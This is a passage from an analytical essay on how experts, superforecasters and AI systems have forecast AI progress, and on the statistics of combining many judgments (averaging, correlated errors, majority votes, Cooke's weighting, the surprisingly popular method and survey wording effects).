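The experts' forecasts for the end of 2025 were close to the straight line, but their forecasts for 2027 were far below it, so they must have expected progress to slow. Some panellists said so in their written explanations, arguing that the fastest progress was over and scores would soon level off. Others argued that gains would get larger as scores approached 50%.

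The log-odds method would have been much too optimistic about 2025. It is unreliable when a score is near zero, because a few problems can change the result greatly. A rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 57%. Starting from the more reliable scores of 19% and 41%, the method gives about 67% for September 2026, hardly more than the 63% from a straight line. Both are far below 94%, so the rest of the increase must have come from something else, such as faster progress or the corrected problems.

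The time horizon forecasts also imply a slowdown. A time horizon has no upper limit, so its growth is easier to follow in doublings. The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months, or about 1.2 doublings. They expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, so the next 1.2 doublings would take three to four years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028 and the public in 2037.

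The forecasts repeatedly assumed that growth was about to slow, but by autumn 2026 it had not. Todd admits to a milder version of this mistake. After progress sped up in 2024, he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. A slowdown is possible, and experts may have had good reasons to expect one. For example, long tasks are harder to build and score, and a model might get stuck on them in ways that short tasks do not reveal.

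### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Some forecasters did much better than the LEAP panel. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted AI's end-of-year results in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
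| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The AI Digest forecasters' FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, while the LEAP experts were ten points too low even though they answered about half a year later. The surveys showed them different existing scores. AI Digest eventually quoted 24%, which OpenAI had announced for its o3 model in December 2024, while LEAP quoted 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests. The lower number may have made the LEAP experts more cautious.

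The AI Digest forecasters were also an unusual group. Most came through social media and a newsletter about AI, and about three quarters said they had some experience in the field. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. This belief does not explain their success by itself, since those who expected such machines to arrive later did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. A one-year forecast is also easier than a five-year one, because errors about the pace of progress have less time to build up.

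The forecasters' worst benchmark error was on Cybench. Some had relied on the test's reputation for being hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that a model was good at hacking. The second group may have judged AI's abilities correctly and still forecast too low a score, since they were predicting what a company would report.

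### Superforecasters and their own trade

Superforecasters have also predicted when AI would overtake them at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions about future events and compares them with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat their score by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033, as Good Judgment reports in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

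In this case, the people who do the work expected AI to catch up soonest. They may have known how much of the benchmark is looking up data and estimating how often similar events happen, which computers do well. Many also said the milestone would mean little. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, quotes one of them who argued that so many AI systems enter the test that one will eventually win by chance.

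In July 2026, the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. This does not prove that the scores are equal, and the February question asked when AI would *beat* the superforecasters, so strictly speaking it is still open. If July counts as the answer, the superforecasters' date was about one and a half to two and a half years too late, the experts' date was two years later than that, and the public's was three years later than the experts'.

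A simple calculation came closer. As of October 2025, the superforecasters led the best AI model by 0.017 on the Brier score, and the best model's score had improved by 0.015 in a year. At that rate, AI would need about 1.1 years to catch up. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* therefore gave November 2026 as the most likely date, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. A straight-line projection worked here because the remaining gap was small compared with the progress AI had already made.

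The result has faced two serious objections. The first is that the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, while the AI systems answer newer ones. The institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty between the questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment likens the comparison to a race that one side left two years ago. The institute agrees that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time and has planned a new round with superforecasters.

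ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and shows entrants the market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 entrants did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it after accounting for how many would do so by luck. The Cassi AI system and the superforecasters came closest. A tie between them on these questions might only mean that both were good at staying near the price.

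In another respect, the comparison favours people. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* noted that it compares single AI models with a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. This applies less to Cassi AI's system, which combines several models.

Some evidence also comes from people and AI systems forecasting at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier claims, objected that claims of AI parity contradicted live results on the forecasting site Metaculus, but newer results weaken that objection. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. This comparison does not depend on scores from 2024, and it suggests that AI had caught up by about mid-2026.

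### Abilities that had already arrived

People sometimes predict that AI will take several years to gain an ability it already has or is about to gain. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

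The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Most of the experts were treating the higher risk as a problem for the next decade, but AI was about to match the virologists. The experts might have revised the 1.5% after seeing the real system, but a government that read only the 0.3% would have had an estimate based on an outdated view of AI.

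The AI Digest forecasters made a similar mistake, despite expecting fast progress. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. According to Epoch AI, many had not expected models to give beginners meaningful help, but the rating is a company's safety decision and doesn't directly measure what beginners can do. In the wet-lab trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help.

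AI researchers have been surprised by progress in their own field. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a website that processes payments and fine-tuning a language model. One RE-Bench problem involves fine-tuning a small language model, and by the end of 2025 the best AI system had scored above the human experts' average across the problems tested. This is consistent with the survey, because an ability with at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 may well arrive in 2025.

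The lag is clearer for a simpler task, writing short Python programs such as one that sorts a list. Todd noted in a 2025 review of expert forecasts that researchers in the 2022 survey expected AI to be able to do this around 2027, and those in the 2023 survey expected it around 2025. AI could arguably do it by 2023 and certainly by 2024, so the second group was probably predicting an ability that already existed.

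In the 2022 survey, researchers also gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, 13 years sooner. The main news between the surveys was the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the 2060 forecast probably reflected an outdated idea of what language models could do, as well as uncertainty about the distant future.

The largest known error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, around 29 years away. In September 2026, 21 months after the predictions, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow.

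The LEAP panel was less wrong. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that, in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The LEAP question was easier to satisfy than the earlier one, since substantial help was enough. A single event with a 10% chance is not strong evidence that the forecasters were wrong, but this one fits the pattern of the other forecasts.

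Some panellists justified their low numbers by pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That record showed how hard the problems were for people, but it was a much weaker guide to AI, whose abilities were changing every few months. Others thought that today's kind of AI could apply known techniques but not invent new concepts.

Some forecasts were low because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Many panellists therefore considered the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, whatever AI achieved. Optimists often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. A different company published the solution about 20 months after that statement.

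This lag has several causes, but no study has measured how much each contributes. Companies test models for months before releasing them, so outsiders are always judging older systems. A virologist or an AI researcher may also have last tried a task on a model that is now out of date. And asking *when* AI will be able to do something suggests that it can't do it yet. A forecaster can avoid some of these errors by trying the task on the best available model before choosing a year.

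### Whether higher scores mean more useful AI

A common reply is that forecasters underestimated test scores but not AI's usefulness. Benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench gives quick, clear feedback and has few tasks running at once, unlike real AI research on millions of lines of code. In the year the top FrontierMath score reached 94%, the best system still completed fewer than one in six of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

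Even if this objection holds, the forecasts were wrong. The panellists who expected 55% on FrontierMath were predicting a score, and the actual score was much higher, whatever it means for work. The objection matters more for anyone who uses the scores to predict jobs or growth.

Measures of real use have also risen faster than expected, though less dramatically. The AI Digest forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave them a starting figure that was a few months old. With a current figure and the fastest growth that many of them assumed, the forecast would have been about $19 billion, still far too low.

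Most LEAP forecasters expected US workers to use generative AI in about 4% of their working hours at the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new math papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of papers, the mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians being more open about using AI, but they would be unlikely to adopt it so quickly if it only did well on tests.

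None of these figures measures value directly, but they are evidence against the idea that forecasters were wrong only about artificial tests.

### Forecasts that were right or too bold

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The AI Digest forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. They also overestimated the SWE-Bench Verified score by seven points, partly because they expected companies to train their models specifically for that test.

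These cases suggest that people can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its effects. Test scores can jump when a company releases a new model, but employers need time to reorganise work, and voters have many other concerns. A forecaster who predicted little economic change because they thought AI was weak could have been right about the economy but wrong about AI.

Leaders of AI companies made the opposite mistake by predicting abilities too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks prominent predictions, had settled five of them by September, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and prominent predictions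 are probably bolder than most.

Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic. He estimates that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress published in April 2025, also held up fairly well. Todd says that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, and that the largest AI company's revenue has grown faster.

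One failed prediction shows how much the verdict depends on the deadline. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen. But according to the news outlet Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's own code contributions in September, 18 months after the prediction. Amodei's prediction was about code in general, though, and a company that builds AI models is likely to use them more than most.

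## What combining many judgements can and cannot repair

Most of the forecasts in the last section were group medians. Combining answers usually improves accuracy, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. But panels of hundreds of people still forecast FrontierMath scores that were far too low, and simple algebra shows why the size of the panels didn't help.

### What an average removes

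Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity whose true value is *T*. Call person *i*'s answer *xᵢ* and the group's average *x̄*. Each person's error is the distance from their answer to the average plus the distance from the average to the truth:

*xᵢ* − *T* = (*xᵢ* − *x̄*) + (*x̄* − *T*)

Now square both sides and average over the whole group. Squaring also produces the term 2(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*x̄* − *T*), but this averages to zero, because the distances above and below the average cancel. Rearranging what is left gives:

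(*x̄* − *T*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *T*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

The group's squared error is the average member's squared error minus the spread of the answers. Averaging therefore removes the spread and nothing else.

Suppose five people forecast that an AI system will score 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on a benchmark. Their average is 20% and the spread is 50. The benefit of averaging depends on where the true score falls:

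| True score | Average member's squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 900 |

If the system scores 22%, the true score falls within the range of answers and the group's average is only two points off. If it scores 50%, every answer was too low. The average is then 30 points off, while a typical member is off by √950, or about 31 points, so averaging reduces the error by less than one point.

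An average also can't fall outside the range of the answers that go into it. The median forecasts of LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 were all about ten points or more too low, so any average of those medians would have been at least about ten points too low as well.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Errors can be related without everyone being wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose each judge's errors average zero over many questions and have variance *σ²*, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ* (rho). The variance of the judges' total error is made up of *n* terms of *σ²* and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *ρσ²*. Dividing by *n²* gives the variance of their average:

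Variance of the average = *σ²*[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

With *ρ* = 0.5, the part in square brackets is 0.625 for four judges and 0.505 for 100. If a single judge's typical error is 20 points, the average has these typical errors:

| Number of judges | Unrelated errors (*ρ* = 0) | Related errors (*ρ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 10 points | 15.8 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 14.2 points |

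The variance of the average stays above *ρσ²* no matter how many judges join. At *ρ* = 0.5, the average of a hundred judges is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Finding people who make different mistakes helps much more than adding similar judges. If 50 of the 100 come from a second group whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, the typical error of the average falls from 14.2 points to 10.1.

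The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but people who judge AI may make the same errors for many reasons. They read about the same product launches and watch the same demonstrations, chosen by companies. If they also assume that tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI, they will be wrong about the same tasks.

Benchmarks can push a whole panel in one direction too. LEAP shows all its panellists the same latest score, so a score that is out of date or unusually low shifts everyone's starting point. Asking more people doesn't correct this. The December 2024 survey that predicted AI's first solution to a famous mathematics problem decades too late had more than 1,000 respondents, but ten times as many would probably have given much the same answer.

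Errors can also cancel across subjects, so checking only the overall result can miss a bias in one of them. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no overall bias in Metaculus's combined forecasts, but the forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of relevant publications.

### When a majority makes things worse

For yes-or-no questions, groups often vote instead of averaging. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed in 1785 when this works. Suppose voters judge independently and each has the same chance *p* of being right. If *p* is above 50%, a majority is more likely to be right than one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below 50%, the majority's chance approaches zero.

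| Chance that one voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Independence matters as much as accuracy. If all 101 voters repeat what they read in the same article, their majority is no more reliable than the article.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), art professionals estimated the market prices of 90 artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so guessed low when a work was unfamiliar. That was sensible for one person, but the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter.

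People judging AI may do something similar. Many bold claims about AI have turned out to be exaggerated, so a rater who knows nothing else about a new claim has good reason to doubt it. A majority of such raters will reject nearly every claim, including the true ones. The OECD's majority verdicts on test questions have the same weakness, because they improve on one researcher's opinion only when most of the researchers would be right.

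### Weighting judges by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which gives accurate judges more influence. Analysts have used it to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

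The analyst then counts where the true answers to the seed questions fell. With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value. Here are two invented experts:

| | Below low value | Low value to median | Median to high value | Above high value | Calibration score |
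|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Dana | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Emil | 0 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 0.0001 |

To get the calibration score, the analyst compares the share of true answers in each range, *sᵢ*, with the expected share, *pᵢ*:

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, and a range with no answers in it adds zero. *D* is 1.8 for Dana and 20.8 for Emil. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least that large by chance. The analyst looks it up in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

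Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward uselessly wide ranges. The analyst therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Even if Emil's information score were twice Dana's, Dana would have about 3,000 times his weight.

Emil's forecasts were too low on most questions, as many people's AI forecasts have been. The method reduces his influence but doesn't correct his answers. If every expert's forecasts are too low like Emil's, no set of weights will help much. In the example where all five forecasts were too low, giving all the weight to the highest one would still have left the group 20 points below the true score.

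It is unclear whether anyone has applied Cooke's full procedure to AI ability. A cruder version, choosing judges by their past accuracy, is common, and it is how superforecasters earn their title. Their record is mostly on geopolitical questions, though, and in the 2022 tournament they forecast AI results less accurately than the experts did. Seed questions need to resemble the real ones, so for AI an analyst could use existing test results that the judges have not seen.

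### Asking people what others will say

A majority can outvote a well-informed minority, and giving more weight to confident people doesn't reliably fix this. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes, and those who said no were about as confident.

The researchers' solution was to ask each person for the right answer and for the share of people who will give each answer. The analyst then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Most of those who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who knew it was Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high. The actual share was lower, so "no" was the *surprisingly popular* answer.

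An example shows why the method works in theory. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would if it were yes. A majority vote would produce a yes in both cases. If everyone knows these two figures but not which case is real, they will predict that between 60% and 90% of people will say yes. The actual share will be below their predictions if the true answer is no and above them if it is yes.

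We can do the same calculation for AI. Suppose a new system can reliably reconcile two accounts, and 100 bookkeepers are asked whether it can. The 30 who have tested it say yes but expect 80% of their colleagues to say no. The other 70 say no and expect 90% of their colleagues to agree.

| | Predicted share | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 87% | 70% | −17 points |
| Yes | 13% | 30% | +17 points |

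The majority says no, but the surprisingly popular answer is yes.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where crowd raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered the questions. On most of the general knowledge questions, the raters' predictions of others' answers were close to an even split, which left little chance to overturn the majority. The economist Aurélien Baillon said in MIT's account of the research that if people have no idea what others think and guess 50%, the method just returns the majority's answer.

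None of those questions was about AI, so the results don't show how well the method would work there. Crowd raters may have only a vague idea of what other people think AI can do. The method also assumes that people who expect to be in the minority know something the others don't. A small group of enthusiasts who believed a misleading demonstration may also expect most people to disagree with them. If the others underestimate how many enthusiasts there are, the wrong answer will be surprisingly popular.

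The method can be used even when there is no measured outcome. The OECD's researchers, for example, rated imaginary systems that nobody was going to build, so no result could show who was right. Ranking several AI models is harder. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes that the original method would require people to predict how votes would divide among every possible order. Five models can be put in 120 orders, so the paper introduces a version that needs only partial rankings and predictions.

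### Discussion between rounds

The OECD based its first ratings of AI on the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A coordinator shares the group's answers with the experts, often with anonymous reasons, and the experts can revise their own answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons can spread information that only one person had.

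Agreement after such a discussion isn't evidence of accuracy. Suppose the five forecasters who said 10% to 30% each move halfway towards their average of 20%, and the true score is 50%:

| | Average member's squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 950 | 50 | 900 |
| After discussion | 912.5 | 12.5 | 900 |

Each forecaster is now closer to the others, and the average member is slightly more accurate, but the group's answer hasn't changed. Discussion improves that answer only if somebody brings information or an argument that moves the average towards the truth. But Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found that crowds did worse when their members could communicate, presumably because their errors were no longer unrelated.

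The OECD's discussion of AI ability changed no ratings, probably because the researchers were picturing different kinds of AI system and could not learn from a group average which kind to rate. The Delphi method may work better when experts agree on the question and have different evidence about the answer.

### How the method of averaging changes a survey's headline

Researchers who combine many forecasts also have to make technical choices that can move the result by decades. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the 2023 survey of AI researchers described in the last section. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast when machines could do so for every *occupation*. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

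The original analysis fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. Such a curve can pass through two points but not always three, so it sometimes misrepresented their answers badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that match all three answers. This barely changed the combined result, probably because most of the original curves had fitted acceptably.

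The choice of average mattered much more. The original analysis took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. If five people give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. For distant years, the mean can be lower than the median. If more than a fifth of respondents give a probability near zero, for example, the mean can't get much above 80%, even if everyone else gives 100%.

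Adamczewski also combined the questions about tasks and occupations, which he regards as two ways of asking nearly the same thing. The table shows when the combined probability reaches each level:

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

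The survey's own report gives 2116 instead of 2110 as the 50% date for occupations. By its figures, changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the answer by 69 years, more than any plausible change in respondents' opinions would. Adamczewski is moderately confident that combining the two questions is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean.

Adamczewski also considered a third kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, but the geometric method falls to about 1%. He could not use it because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole result zero.

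No choice of average can settle what the researchers believed, because their answers differed with how the question was asked. Half of them gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. In the first group, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of machines mastering every task within 20 years. In the second, the median probability for the same 20 years was 30%.

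The published charts could also make the researchers look more united than they were. They showed a band around the average, which measured how much the average might change with a different sample of respondents. With thousands of respondents, that band is narrow even if people disagree widely. For the combined question, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Articles that cite the survey often leave out even more. Of the seven Adamczewski found that cited its dates for full automation, six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks.

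### AI systems as additional judges

AI systems can now add their own forecasts to a group's. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that in a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. By 2024, the combined forecasts of 12 language models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of a crowd of 925 people over three months.

The statistical tie on Metaculus in summer 2026 followed several earlier contests between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of each team's forecasts. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems can't copy them. In the table, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

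| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. For spring, Metaculus reported a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions, so the teams could have been equally good or either could have been slightly better.

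Individual professionals kept more of their lead. Nine of the ten beat every AI system in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. Since the teams nearly tied, combining forecasts seems to have helped the AI systems more than the people. This could be because the AI systems' errors were less alike than the people's, or it could be luck.

Larger teams of AI systems did not always forecast better. In spring, the best system scored −4.51 alone and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but much larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08. Leaving out weak forecasters helped far more than adding extra ones. Metaculus chose its top ten by their results on other questions, so its comparison is also a simple test of weighting judges by their record.

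AI systems have also done well individually in the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines compete on about 50 questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans came first and second in spring and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted five AI systems in the summer contest's top ten on 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the standings are public. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. With so few questions, luck plays a large part in who wins, but these results fit the near-ties between the teams and AI's rough parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench.

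An accurate AI forecaster is most useful to a group if its errors differ from those of the other members. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one such system, recommends averaging several independent runs. This reduces random variation, but the runs can still share the underlying model's errors. According to Good Judgment, the top systems on ForecastBench may mostly repeat prediction market prices, which would add little to a group that has already seen them.

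### Whether their skill extends to AI

Skill at forecasting elections and car deliveries may not carry over to AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes AI as an anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, these forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year, not long before OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Alexander notes that some experts don't think forecasting AI poses a special problem, but this error, like most of the others, was an underestimate.

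The human and AI forecasters may well share the same bias. Language models learn from what people have written, and much of the writing about AI in their training data describes older and weaker systems. Searching the news can bring them up to date, but *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news made language models more accurate on some subjects and less accurate on others. This was partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events, both of which are common in AI news.

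Giving forecasters the same instructions can add another shared error. Metaculus ran 65 AI systems of its own with the same prompt, which told them that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions about politics or business, but it would push all 65 forecasts in the wrong direction for benchmark scores that double within a year.

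Many questions about AI ability are conditional, such as whether a system could do a job if a firm gave it better tools. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

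The Metaculus results can't yet show how well AI systems forecast developments in AI. The spring tournament included questions about AI, but Metaculus did not report a separate score for them. The comparison with professionals used only 99 questions from a tournament that covered 17 subjects, so even a separate score would probably be too uncertain to be useful.

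## How to ask what AI can do

Averaging or weighting the answers cannot fix a badly worded question. The OECD's researchers disagreed about numeracy mainly because they had pictured different AI systems, and combining their ratings could not settle which system they should have pictured. Careful wording can prevent some of these errors, but a test would often be more informative than anyone's opinion.

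### Whether to ask at all

A firm that wants to know whether an AI system can reconcile its accounts can test the system on some of them. If it tries 30 jobs, allows up to $50 of computation for each and has three accountants each spend 20 minutes grading every result, the computation costs at most $1,500 and the grading takes 30 hours of the accountants' time. Unlike a benchmark score, the result applies to the firm's own books, and it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about how the system would do.

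Some questions can't be answered by testing. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and no responsible government would let beginners try to make a dangerous virus to see whether AI helps them. Other tests would be too large. Running a model 30 times on each of the 18,796 task statements in the US Department of Labor's database would produce more than 560,000 results, and somebody would have to grade each one.

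Testing a small random sample of tasks can correct a survey about all of them. Suppose raters estimate an AI system's success rate on 1,000 office tasks, and their estimates average 55%. A researcher then tests the system on 200 of the tasks, chosen at random. The raters' estimates for those 200 average 54%, but the system succeeds on 69%, so the raters were 15 points too low. Adding 15 points to their overall average gives an estimate of 70% for all 1,000 tasks, with a margin of about six points either way. This only works if the 200 tasks are a random sample, because raters may be wrong by a different amount on tasks chosen for being easy to test.

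Even a direct test depends on people to choose the tasks and set the standard. A test designer may not know, as a bookkeeper does, that chasing missing receipts takes up half the morning. The people who will rely on the work should decide what counts as good enough before they see any of the AI's output. Otherwise they can easily adjust the standard to fit the result.

### How the form of a question changes the answer

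The survey of AI researchers that Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 included an experiment on wording. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the researchers named the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and half gave its chance within set numbers of years. Some answered about every *task* and others about every *occupation*. Adamczewski lists the median answers:

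| | Researchers who named a number of years | Researchers who gave a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For every task, the 50% point was 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and got 17 and 34 years. Each researcher was randomly assigned a format, so a difference of opinion between the two groups probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

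The format also affected answers about a single job. Researchers who gave probabilities thought there was a 50% chance that machines could fully replace shop assistants by 2043. About 85% of those who named years thought the chance would reach 50% by then.

The cause is unknown. One possibility is that asking for the year with a 90% chance assumes such a year exists, whereas a doubter asked for probabilities can enter 0%. Sandkühler and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

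Replacing "task" with "occupation" made an even larger difference, and it did so in all three rounds of the survey:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This order is hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

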